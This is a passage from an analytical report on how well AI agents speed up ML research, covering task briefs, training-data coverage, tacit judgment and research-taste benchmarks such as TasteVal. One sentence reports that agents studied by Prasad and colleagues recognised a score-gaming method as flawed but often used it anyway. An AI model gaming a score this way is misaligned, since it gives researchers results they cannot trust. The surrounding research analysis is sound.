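| Short brief with no corrections | 20 minutes | 20% | 237 minutes | 1.01 |
| Full brief | 90 minutes | 50% | 235 minutes | 1.02 |
| Short brief, then corrections | 20 + 30 minutes | 50% | 195 minutes | 1.23 |
| Shared documentation for ten loaders | 9 minutes each | 50% | 154 minutes | 1.56 |

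The full brief and the short one take almost the same total time once failures are counted. Each failure takes 240 minutes, so the extra 70 minutes of writing are worthwhile only if they raise the success rate by at least 29 percentage points. A researcher who is unsure whether a detail matters can often leave it out and see what happens, if a mistake would be easy to notice.

A researcher who corrects the agent as it works has to supply only the information it turned out to lack, but someone has to keep checking what it is doing. Three ten-minute corrections spread over an afternoon could take more than 30 minutes of the researcher's time if each one interrupts other work. This approach suits mistakes that show up early. If an agent has misunderstood the purpose of a 48-hour run, the researcher needs to find out before the run starts.

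Shared documentation gives the best result here because there are ten similar loaders. For a single loader it would be no better than a full brief. It also needs maintenance, since an agent may follow an outdated instruction that a colleague would know to ignore. Lists of failed experiments are probably a good place to start. They take a few minutes each to write while the details are fresh, and they go out of date more slowly than descriptions of code. New colleagues can use them too, a benefit the speedup formula leaves out.

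It is often best to do small jobs oneself. In the base example, the researcher can spend up to 95 minutes (p × h − v) explaining the task before delegation stops being worthwhile. The expert who can write the loader in an hour can spend only five minutes explaining it.

### How an under-specified brief shows in the output

An agent given a poor brief often produces work that looks finished. For example, the code for the arithmetic loader that shuffles its examples is fine, but it does the wrong task. More often, the agent does roughly the right thing in a way that doesn't suit the project.

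One open-source task that METR gave an agent in 2025 was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores in several parts. The instructions specified how people would call the function and linked to a related one. The project's developer used an existing function to count the characters. The agent wrote a new one and added three input checks that the developer's version didn't have. These differences aren't necessarily bugs, but a project that accepts many such changes ends up with several functions that do the same thing and no consistent rule about where to check inputs.

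An agent can miss knowledge about a project even when it is public. METR reviewed all 18 tasks in that test and judged that none required private information, because the projects are well documented and their developers discuss everything in public. Even so, all 15 submissions that METR checked by hand had at least three of the five kinds of fault it looked for, such as missing tests. METR thinks project-specific instructions with good examples might have helped. The agent used a model from early 2025, and newer models may be better at finding a project's rules on their own.

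When the output is wrong, the researcher can test whether the brief or the agent was at fault by adding the missing sentence and running the task again. If "keep the examples in order" fixes the loader, the sentence belongs in the shared documentation. If the agent still shuffles the examples, a longer brief is unlikely to help. The researcher can also give the same brief to two agents separately. If their results differ in a way that matters, the brief probably left a decision open, and the researcher can settle it before the next attempt. This comparison won't reveal a wrong choice that both agents make, so it also helps to ask the agent to list its assumptions before it starts. Reading "I will shuffle the examples" takes a few seconds, while discovering it from a failed experiment could take two days.

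## How well the work is covered by training data

Someone who asks an agent to write a data loader might name the library to use, but will rarely explain how it works. If the model didn't learn that in training, the agent has to rely on whatever documentation it can find, or guess.

### How training covers a task

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing and code. A model that has seen a function call thousands of times can predict its name, the order of its arguments and the lines that usually follow. This makes a first attempt more likely to work, which raises p, the unaided success rate.

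The company then trains the model with reinforcement learning, in environments that each contain a problem, files, tools and an automatic check. The model gets better at writing code, running tests, reading errors and trying again. This raises p most on longer tasks, where the first attempt rarely works.

Popular software tends to be covered by both public examples and practice problems. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how to produce coding problems in bulk by inserting bugs into a working project until its own tests fail. Well-known projects with many tests are ideal for this. Practice can also make up for a lack of public examples. *From Experience to Expertise* (2026) describes two systems that used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach models the languages of less common AI chips, although shortages of expert data and computing power limit this approach.

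Training data includes many examples of training loops in PyTorch, a popular ML library, because they appear in years of tutorials and public projects. Those sources don't include a lab's private cluster software, which may be one reason agents do poorly on code for serving models. The lab could train a model on its own code, but outside models would still not be trained on it.

A model can't have learned a method published after its training cutoff, but most of the code around that method may still resemble code in its training data. For example, a new optimiser might change five lines of a 300-line training script, and an agent could get those five lines wrong while writing the rest correctly.

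### The data loader in a rare framework

Suppose the researcher needs the same loader in different frameworks, and only the success rate changes. The rates here are illustrative.

| Framework | Success rate | Human time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very popular | 80% | 93 minutes | 2.58 |
| Base example | 50% | 165 minutes | 1.45 |
| In-house, with documentation in the prompt | 40% | 189 minutes | 1.27 |
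| In-house, without documentation | 10% | 261 minutes | 0.92 |

Collecting the documentation and delegating the loader is quicker than writing it by hand only if the collecting takes the researcher less than 51 minutes.

Holding the other numbers fixed is a simplification, because a person also works more slowly in a framework with few examples online, so h and r may rise. If the loader took six hours by hand, the speedup would be 0.98 without documentation and 1.38 with it.

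### The same problems in common and rare languages

The cleanest way to measure coverage is to keep the problem and its tests the same and change only the programming language. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on the same 227 hard programming problems in nine languages.

| Languages | Public GitHub projects per language | Problems solved on the first attempt |
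|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 18.7 to 21.5 million | 59–89% |
| Racket, Julia, Haskell, Lua, R | 22,000 to 981,000 | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 400 to 2,900 | 0–1% |

The most popular language in the middle row has about a twentieth as many projects as Python or Java, yet the best score in that row is close to the best in the top row. So a task seems to need some coverage, but perhaps not a huge amount. Gleam and MoonBit are ordinary general-purpose languages, so their difficulty probably doesn't explain the collapse in scores. The models are old, though, and newer ones were probably trained on more code in both languages.

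*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on 80 problems in five deliberately strange programming languages, such as Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the strange languages, even with the language's documentation in the prompt. This gap probably overstates the effect of training data coverage, because the strange languages are also hard to use by design.

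### Research code newer than the training data

Benchmark builders have tried to avoid familiar code by using recent papers. *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025) took 100 tasks from 36 language-processing papers published in 2024. In each task, a model gets the paper's description of an algorithm and the surrounding code, and has to write one missing function. The papers were new to many models at the time, but not to models trained in 2026.

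PaperBench (2025) asks agents to reproduce published ML papers. *EvoMaster* (2026) reports a score of 74.4% on the part that grades the code. Current models may well have been trained on those papers, or on other people's code for them, so the score doesn't show how well an agent would reproduce a method too new to be in its training data.

*FrontierCS 2* is a harder successor. Mang and colleagues take the code that researchers released with a paper, delete the paper's main contribution and ask an agent to write something better. The agent has no internet access, so it can't download the original. It has five hours and can submit versions for scoring as it works. To pass, its final version must beat or stay within a set margin of the original on every measure, including on test cases the agent has never seen.

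The best of 12 agents, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of the 48 tasks, and there were 16 tasks that no agent passed. These figures understate how often agents can write working research code, because a correct copy of the original can still fail. In one video generation task, most of the agents' programs were faster than the original on every clip, but all of them missed at least one of the image quality limits.

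The benchmark doesn't isolate coverage either. Its source papers range from 2008 to 2026, and Mang and colleagues don't report separate results for papers published after each model's training data ends. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) provides a better comparison. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on Linux crashes, and the model did better on bugs that developers had fixed before its January 2025 knowledge cutoff than on later ones. The advantage was about 7% in resolving the crash and 23% in writing almost the same fix as the developers. Some of the later bugs were in different parts of Linux, but the 23% gap is large enough to suggest that the model had learned something about the earlier fixes.

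### When a model has seen the answers

If training data contain a benchmark's answers, a model may score well by recalling them. This is called contamination, and it would make p look higher than it will be on a researcher's own code.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured contamination in current models by showing each one the first 40% of a code change from a public project and asking for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the changes almost word for word, compared with 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 did no better on the projects it could reproduce, where its completion rate was 4.6 percentage points lower than elsewhere (confidence interval from 17.6 points lower to 7.9 higher). When it could reproduce a change exactly, its own solution to the same task contained only 20% of those lines on average.

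That interval is consistent with a modest benefit from memory, but the result suggests that coverage helps mainly by making a model fluent in a language and its usual patterns. That fluency would carry over to a researcher's new project in the same language.

A model's stated cutoff date is a poor guide to what it has memorized. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) compared models' performance on original and reworded versions of programming contest problems. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2025. On problems from just after the start of that month, rewording still lowered Gemini's performance but made almost no difference to Claude's, even though Claude's training data run to July.

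The form of the questions can also affect whether scores drop after a model's training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) found that models were worse at filling in words missing from a paper's abstract if the paper came out after their cutoff. The drop disappeared on multi-step questions that another model had written from the same papers. A benchmark with no drop at the cutoff could therefore still contain material that the models have seen.

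### How much documentation helps

Documentation can supply some of the information missing from a model's training data. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on kernels, small programs that control how a chip carries out an operation such as multiplying matrices. There are many public kernels for Nvidia's chips but far fewer in Pallas, Google's language for its own chips (TPUs). Gemini 3 Flash had up to 144 attempts at each of 50 kernels.

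| Method | Correct kernels | Kernels faster than Google's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 13 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Attempts with error messages and timings | 32 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| The same, plus documentation and examples | 48 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Documentation plus a search that builds on the best attempts | 45 of 50 | 38 of 50 |

Documentation raised the share of correct single attempts from 5.8% to 37.3%. Error messages alone were much less useful because they omit many of the rules a Pallas kernel must follow.

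An agent that succeeded on 5.8% of attempts produced a correct kernel for 64% of the tasks when it had 144 tries and an automatic check. When checking is automatic, thin training-data coverage may add more computing time than human time. A correct kernel that is slower than the compiler's isn't much use, though, so the relevant p for someone who wants faster code is in the last column.

Tschand and colleagues' data don't settle whether documentation matters more than a larger model, although the paper concludes that it does. On five kernels, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro without documentation averaged 2.43 times the compiler's speed, while Flash with documentation averaged 1.59 times. Pro with documentation reached 3.82 times, so it is probably worth having both.

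Documentation may help less when it contradicts what the model learned. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 older models a description of each of 270 recent changes to libraries such as NumPy, JAX and PyTorch. Adding the full documentation raised the share of answers that used the change from 75% to 93%. Among those answers, the share that ran rose from 43% to 66%, and asking the models to reason and then check their own code raised it to about 74%.

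Even with documentation, only 58% of attempts to use a modified function ran, compared with 64% for entirely new functions and 77% for replacements of old ones. The models seem to have had more trouble changing how they used a function they had already learned than using a new one.

Giving a model examples or retrieved documentation has had mixed results. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) found that examples chosen to suit the type of kernel helped considerably on Pallas and on the language for Huawei's chips. In Sharma and Chopra's strange languages, three solved examples raised scores by less than a percentage point. Giagnorio and colleagues tried both examples and retrieved documentation for Gleam and MoonBit, but further pretraining on the little public code available worked better, raising scores to about 15%. They got above 25% by also transferring the ability to follow instructions from another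 version of the same model. Such training might be worthwhile for a team that uses a rare language every day, but not for writing one data loader.

### Why the effect of coverage is hard to isolate

Software with many users usually has good documentation, helpful error messages and thorough tests. If an agent does better with a popular library, any of these could be the reason. In the speedup formula, popularity can lower s and v as well as raise p.

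Tasks that are rare in training data are often harder in themselves. *AscendCraft* (2026) notes that the chips with few public kernels also have stricter rules about memory and timing than ordinary graphics chips. *Imaging-101* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce scientific imaging methods, found success rates of 21% to 43% for methods from the decades before 2000 and at most 17% for later ones. Models have probably seen more of the older work, but the newer methods also need much longer programs.

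If an agent knows the library but has no way to test its code, more documentation is unlikely to improve a poor result.

### Signs of thin coverage and a quick test

The most obvious sign of poor coverage is a call to a function that doesn't exist. In the kernel tests, misuse of Pallas, including invented functions, spoiled 94% of attempts that had error messages but no documentation, and 60% when documentation was added. An agent may also call a function by its old name or pass arguments that the current version no longer accepts. These mistakes are easy to notice because they usually cause a crash.

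Somewhat better coverage can produce errors that are harder to notice. In the three rarest languages in Sharma and Chopra's study, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's programs failed before they started. In the two less rare languages, most programs started, but 35% to 60% of all attempts ran and gave the wrong answer.

In research, the most harmful symptom of poor coverage may be that the agent reverts to the standard method. Suppose a new optimiser differs from a common one only in the order of two steps, and the agent writes them in the usual order. The training run finishes normally, and the results match the common optimiser's because that is what the agent implemented. The researcher may then abandon a good idea without having tested it.

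A researcher can check for thin coverage in about a quarter of an hour:

1. Turn off search, start a new session and ask for the smallest useful program in the framework, such as one that loads a file and prints ten rows. Run it and look for invented or outdated calls.
2. Ask for the same program in a popular framework. If that fails too, the problem is probably the request or the task.
3. Repeat the first request with the relevant documentation and one working example in the prompt. If the errors disappear, include the same material when delegating the real task.
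4. For a new or changed method, find an input on which the old and new versions should give different results, and run the agent's code on it.

The last step has the best evidence. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied repairs to programs after 60 documented changes to Python, Node.js and SQLite in *Accepted but Wrong*. Checks on typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs, and adding one input based on the release note cut this to 6.5%. Those repairs were combinations of prepared code fragments. The extra input helped less when GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model they tested, wrote whole programs. The model made few mistakes, but 48% of its wrong programs still got through, down from 71% without the extra input. For the optimiser, a researcher could work out one update by hand and compare it with the agent's, which takes a few minutes and could prevent a wasted two-day run.

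## Judgment that researchers cannot write down

A researcher will check an agent's optimiser by hand only if something makes them suspicious. Someone who has trained hundreds of models may feel that a run's results are too similar to the old optimiser's and go back to the code. If a colleague asks what made them suspicious, they may say only that the results looked wrong. People can't put a skill like this in a brief, and it isn't obvious how an AI could learn it.

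### Knowing more than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, used cycling as an example. Cyclists keep their balance by making many small movements, but they can ride perfectly well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of what these movements are. Polanyi thought much scientific skill works the same way. A medical student can learn a list of symptoms from a textbook, but learns to recognise the disease only by practising on patients under a teacher's guidance.

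Polanyi accepted that people can put part of a skill into words later. Motion studies can identify some of the movements, which may help in training. But a learner who knows all the movements still has to discover how to coordinate them, so Polanyi thought such descriptions would always be incomplete.

In 2014 the economist David Autor called this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs had resisted computers. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer has written, so somebody has to know them. Computers took over a lot of bookkeeping, filing and repetitive factory work because people could state the rules. Computers took over much less of the work of cleaners, cooks, managers and scientists. The Kenan Institute, a business research centre, contrasts calculating pi to many decimal places, which people can program a computer to do, with cleaning a hotel room where a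 guest has left belongings everywhere.

### A laser that nobody could build from a paper

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) studies tacit knowledge in laser building, where success is easy to recognise because a laser either works or doesn't. In 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. Scientists went on to publish a lot about it. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or staff had moved between them. Another group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when it didn't work and they couldn't see why.

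Even a visit was often not enough, because the people with working lasers didn't fully understand them. One laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that scientists then thought insignificant. Experts also passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory couldn't machine the electrodes at all. But electrodes filed roughly to shape worked in another laboratory, and lengths of aluminium banister rail worked in an American one.

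The study doesn't clearly separate knowledge that scientists couldn't put into words from knowledge they chose to withhold. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Some of the published articles also left out details on purpose. More open laboratories could have fixed that part of the problem by writing the details down.

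In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins later divided what scientists learn from each other in person into five kinds. The ML examples here are illustrative, and the last example is Collins's own.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert withholds a detail, or a journal has no room for it | A paper leaves out the settings that failed |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise that a newcomer needs to be told, and the newcomer doesn't know to ask | Nobody mentions that the examples must stay in order |
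| Ostensive | People can show it but not describe it | How jagged a healthy training graph looks |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without noticing | Always reading a few raw examples before starting a run |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, and may never be able to say | Forming sentences in one's native language |

Better documentation can deal with the first two, and with the fourth once somebody notices the habit.

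Collins studied attempts to measure how long a sapphire crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. A Moscow team had reported very high values for about 20 years, but nobody in the West matched them until 1999, when one of the Russians worked alongside a team in Glasgow. Some of what he showed them was easy to state, such as hanging the crystal from a shorter thread. But the thread also needed a little grease, and the experimenters could judge the right amount only by eye. The Glasgow team also learned patience from him. After a morning of similar low readings, they would have been tempted to accept the result, but he would keep making tiny changes for days.

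### Learning the skill from examples

The standard reply to Polanyi's paradox is that machine learning works without anyone stating the rules. The Kenan Institute says AI can learn from tacit information, as people do. Nobody can fully explain how they recognise a leopard, but people can label photographs of leopards. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right answer about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

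AI can also pass on skills that people learned through experience. The Bulwark's *An Unexpected Role for AI in the Workplace* describes a chat tool that gave workers, on the job, the strategies of more skilled colleagues. The least skilled workers became 35% more productive. The most skilled gained nothing, and unneeded advice seems to have made them slightly worse. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) also sees AI as a chance to extend expertise to more workers.

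Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, hold that people can gain tacit knowledge only through social interaction. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins compares science to learning a language or a culture. Language models are hard to reconcile with this view, because Collins wrote in 2001 that people could pass on the ability to form sentences only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation, and models have since acquired it by training on text. He could reply that this training is a kind of emulation, but then a model might also learn to debug by emulating researchers.

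Models learned language from an enormous amount of text, but there is no comparable record of experienced researchers looking at failing runs. Success with language therefore doesn't show that models can learn every unstated skill. Having examples with their outcomes matters more than whether anyone can put the skill into words. Without the outcomes, a model can only copy what the expert did, including the mistakes.

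### Four judgments in hands-on ML work

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* suggests that AI companies can get examples of judgment by generating many labelled cases for tasks such as spotting odd data or raising an alarm during a run, and by recording what their own researchers type. Recordings would show what a researcher did, but often not why, or what they noticed and decided to ignore. Each source is more useful for some judgments than for others.

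A loss curve plots a model's error during training. Real curves have bumps, and an experienced researcher can often tell a harmless bump from the start of a collapse. Software can save the curve and settings of every run, but if the researcher stops a run, nobody finds out whether it would have recovered. The records therefore lack outcomes for the runs that experts thought hopeless. A company could fill this gap by letting some of those runs finish, though this would use more computing time.

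Researchers often begin to suspect a data bug when they notice a small oddity, such as a model that learns one category much faster than the others. If someone fixes the bug, the project's history usually contains the code from before and after. Undiscovered bugs leave no such record, so a dataset marked as clean may just be unexamined. A company can also create examples with known answers by deliberately damaging good data, perhaps by duplicating rows or swapping labels. But this only produces bugs that someone thought of, and experienced researchers are probably most useful for catching bugs that nobody anticipated.

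A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model's numbers change at each step. Experienced researchers know which of thirty settings to try first. Teams often run sweeps, which train the same model with many combinations of settings and save every score, so both examples and outcomes exist, at least for small models. A sweep can also show that the experts are wrong, as the banister rail did. The transformer example is a harder case, because a model can't learn that a setting matters if the logs leave it out. In ML, the missing setting might be the version of a software library.

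The sense that a result is too good is probably the least documented of these judgments. Suppose a researcher expects a score of 70, gets 95, and suspects that test questions have leaked into the training data. If there is a leak, the researcher fixes it and may delete the false score. If there isn't, the suspicion probably goes unrecorded. If nobody gets suspicious, a false result can stand for years. Published corrections provide some examples, but only of errors that somebody caught. A team could build a better record by writing down each suspicion before investigating it, and the finding afterwards.

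If the records matter this much, AI will probably learn to watch runs and tune settings long before it learns when to doubt a good score. Noticing a problem may also not be enough to make AI avoid it. The agents Prasad and colleagues tested usually recognised that something was wrong with a method that gamed the score, but often used it anyway.

### Reports from OpenAI and other researchers

Office-hours attendance and support-channel posts at OpenAI fell during 2026, which is the most interesting evidence that AI has picked up some of this hands-on skill. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers' use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs also grew notably between January and August.

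However, some questions in a support channel are about documentation, such as "Which option turns on the new storage system?", and an agent that can read the code should be able to answer them. Others, such as "Why has my loss been flat since yesterday?", may need judgment. OpenAI gives only the number of posts, so the fall could be mostly in documentation questions. Its systems may also have become easier to use. Sorting a sample of posts from before and after the fall by type would give much better evidence about judgment.

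In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, ML researcher Raffel (2026) describes giving Google's Gemini Flash 3 a basic description of some experiments and pointers to the relevant documentation. In fifteen minutes, and for less than a dollar, the model wrote the scripts, debugged them and launched the jobs. Raffel says this would have taken a day or two by hand, and that models can now watch jobs, debug and analyse results. The experiments were still running at the time of writing, so the example doesn't show that the results were sound.

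Researchers are less positive about AI assistance with work that is less well specified. Raffel has heard that models are worse at coming up with ideas, but suspects this may soon change. Greenblatt's agents got much less done on a hard AI research task than on software that was easy to test. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that research involves taste and other intangibles that nobody really knows how to train for. OpenAI says people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

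These reports don't show how much of the agents' difficulty comes from poor judgment. Loosely specified tasks also tend to have missing context and results that are slow to check, and either could make an agent seem to have poor judgment.

### The data loader with an experienced debugger

In the base example, a failed loader costs the researcher 240 minutes because they start again from scratch. Suppose instead that the researcher looks at the start of a loss curve, guesses that the loader is repeating some examples, and repairs the agent's code in an hour. If every failure goes like this and nothing else changes:

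human time with AI = 20 + 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 minutes

speedup = 240 ÷ 75 = 3.2

The researcher's own judgment has more than doubled the speedup, with the same agent.

If a better agent could diagnose and fix half of its failures, its success rate would rise to 75%. This would save an hour for the researcher who has to start again after a failure (from 165 minutes to 105), but only 15 minutes for the experienced debugger (from 75 to 60). This resembles the result with the chat tool, where the least skilled workers gained the most.

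Researchers usually learn to debug by fixing their own failed runs, and delegation takes away some of that practice. One response to Autor in *The AI Expertise Paradox* (Issues in Science and Technology) agrees that high-level judgment will remain essential, but warns that as AI takes over routine work, people may get less of the "productive struggle" that builds it. A new researcher could then get quick results from an agent for a year and still not know what to do when the agent fails.

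### Judgment at each stage of research

In *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) define judgment as the ability to evaluate the significance of how things are or could be, both in practice and for what people value. This is broader than skill at a particular task and includes sensitivity to context, weighing conflicting goals, guessing at causes and drawing analogies.

They divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. A team's productivity is the product of one factor for each stage:

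productivity = questions × ideas × designs × testing

If AI makes a team ten times as productive at testing, but the team also starts choosing questions half as well, its overall productivity rises only fivefold. Poor judgment at an early stage can therefore cancel much of the gain from faster work later. But the formula predicts a larger gain from AI than the sum of minutes used for the data loader, because a tenfold gain at one stage gives a tenfold gain overall, even if the other three stages don't change. In the sum, the minutes that AI doesn't save limit the total speedup.

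Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect people to keep an advantage where data are sparse, because AI models do best when they can interpolate from large amounts of data. They assume this for roughly the next ten years without testing it, and they don't rule out AI eventually acquiring human-level judgment. By their reasoning, reading loss curves should be one of the easier kinds of judgment for AI to acquire, since every training run produces more data. There are far fewer examples of generating a good research question, and the outcome may take years to arrive.

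### Telling tacit judgment from missing documentation

When an agent keeps making poor decisions on some kind of task, it may lack a skill or only a few facts. Two experts can help to find out which:

1. Give both experts the same cases, such as 20 loss curves cut off halfway through runs that finished. Each decides separately which runs to stop.
2. Compare their answers with each other and with what happened.
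3. Ask each expert for reasons, still separately.
4. Give those reasons to the agent and try it on new cases.

| Experts' answers | Their reasons | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly agree | The same, and clear enough to write down | Missing documentation | Add the reasons to the brief |
| Mostly agree | Vague or different | Tacit judgment | Collect more examples with outcomes |
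| Often disagree | One expert knows something the other doesn't | Missing documentation | Share the facts and ask again |
| Often disagree | Both know the same facts | No reliable shared skill, or too little evidence in the curves | Run the experiment |

One case isn't enough, because two people who guess at random will agree on about half of yes-or-no questions. They would agree on at least 17 out of 20 questions less than once in 700 attempts. Even strong agreement can mislead if the experts learned the same bad habit from the same team, so comparing their answers with the outcomes is important.

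The fourth step is necessary because people can be wrong about their own reasons. Polanyi describes an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects learned to expect a shock after those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. Similarly, a researcher may say they judge a run by the height of a spike when they are really responding to how quickly the curve comes down again. If the stated reason helps the agent on new cases, it belongs in the documentation. If it doesn't, the expert may be relying on something else, or the agent may be unable to apply the reason.

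Interviews will still miss anything that neither expert thinks to mention. Having one expert repeat the other's work from written notes can help. *Replication after Collins*, a study of psychologists repeating earlier experiments, found that attempting a replication makes researchers reflect on the skill and experience involved. Each question the second expert has to ask points to a gap in the notes. In the 1970s, staff at one American laboratory were following an unusually thorough article on the TEA laser, with scale drawings and part numbers, but they still began by telephoning its authors to check that the tolerances were right.

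Collins also recommends that scientists report how many attempts a result took at first and how many it usually takes now. For a training method, the note might be "40 runs before the first stable one, about three now". An agent or a new colleague would then know not to give up after two failures.

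## Choosing research directions and designing experiments

Knowing that a method took 40 runs to work helps someone who has already decided to try it, but deciding beforehand that it is worth trying 40 times takes research taste. Tests from autumn 2026 measure parts of this skill directly, and on one part the best model now outperforms the experts who took the same test.

### Why the five properties predict small gains

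A team leader may have to choose next quarter's research direction, and a researcher may have to design an experiment to decide between two explanations. Suppose a model trained on easy arithmetic problems before hard ones scores two points higher than usual. The order may have helped, or the sorting script may also have removed duplicates, which would have helped in any order. Once someone has thought of the duplicates, it is easy to design an experiment that separates the two explanations, such as training on the same deduplicated problems in random order.

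The ratings below are illustrative.

| Property | Choose next quarter's direction | Design the deciding experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Very poor, because nobody sees what the rejected directions would have produced | Fair, because a colleague can check the logic but may miss a third explanation |
| Feedback delay | Months | As long as the run takes |
| Self-contained context | Poor, because the choice depends on other teams' plans and last year's failures | Fair, because the code and logs are in files but people's doubts about them often aren't |
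| Training data coverage | Thin, because papers rarely describe the directions a team turned down | Good for standard comparisons, thin for the team's own setup |
| Tacit judgment | A great deal | Some |

Suppose designing an experiment takes four hours by hand, like the data loader in the base example. The researcher spends an hour telling the agent what the team has tried and another hour checking its design for flaws, and the design is usable 30% of the time. The human time with AI is 60 + 60 + 0.7 × 240 = 288 minutes, a speedup of 0.83. Choosing a research direction suits AI assistance even less. To check whether an agent picked the best direction, the team leader has to think through the alternatives, which is most of the job. Once the checking time v is as large as the time by hand h, the speedup stays below 1 however good the agent is.

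However, counting minutes is a poor way to estimate the value of a better choice of experiment. In the example of the data loader followed by a 48-hour run, each experiment takes 52 hours when the loader is written by hand. If one in five experiments is useful, each useful result takes 5 × 52 = 260 hours. An agent that only speeds up the loader reduces this to about 254 hours, a speedup of 1.02. If AI also helped the researcher choose well enough that one experiment in four was useful, each useful result would take 4 × 50.75 = 203 hours, a speedup of 1.28. Better choices save more time because they avoid whole runs, including the waiting that faster coding doesn't reduce.

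### Who makes these decisions now

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Its agents produced more output for every kind of research work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of it.

That share probably understates how often researchers ask agents for advice. If a plan fills one page and its code fills a hundred, planning is about 1% of the output even if every project starts with a request for a plan. The figure also doesn't show whether people do their own planning because agents do it badly or because they prefer to.

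Other companies seem to work in a similar way. METR assessed the risks from agents inside four leading AI companies in early 2026. It saw no sign that any of them left its research agenda or budget to agents, according to Kanke (2026) in *rTaste*.

### Models against experts in TasteVal

Most tests of research agents measure research taste and coding skill together, so a model with good ideas and buggy code looks the same as one with bad ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the result. The tested model then chooses what to try next, and the cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours have passed.

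The eight tasks are secret, to keep them out of training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published another task that they didn't use. The task is to select 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a messy pool about ten times that size, in nine languages. The score depends on how well a small model trained on the selection predicts clean text.

Twenty-four experts did the tasks through the same coding agent, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt counted as the human baseline.

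Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much chip time experts and models needed to reach the same score. If an expert needed 40 hours and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Opus 4.8 had 0.84, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.30, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. So Opus 5.5 probably beat the experts, though the size of its lead is very uncertain. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

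Models have improved much faster at reaching a good result efficiently than at reaching a better one. The multiplier, which does not increase when a model goes far beyond the expert's result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023.

None of the best work was very original. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the tested models' final submissions and found no component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% changed a part. Forty hours on one chip may leave little room for invention, so this test can't show whether people are better than models at inventing new methods.

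The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest ones began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that variation. The model rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely dropped an idea halfway through.

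### What happens when the score is hidden

TasteVal tasks need judgment, but the files contain everything needed to start, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. Under the five-property account, these features should help AI a lot.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this by hiding the metric in four of the tasks. They told the models that their work would be scored but not how, so the models had to build their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Opus 5.0 often built its test from public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

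With only four tasks, both drops could be due to chance. The experts could also see the metric, and hiding it might have slowed them just as much. If the halving is real and applies to Opus 5.5 too, that model without the metric would be roughly level with experts who had it. A model incapable of judgment would probably do much worse.

### Predicting results before running the experiment

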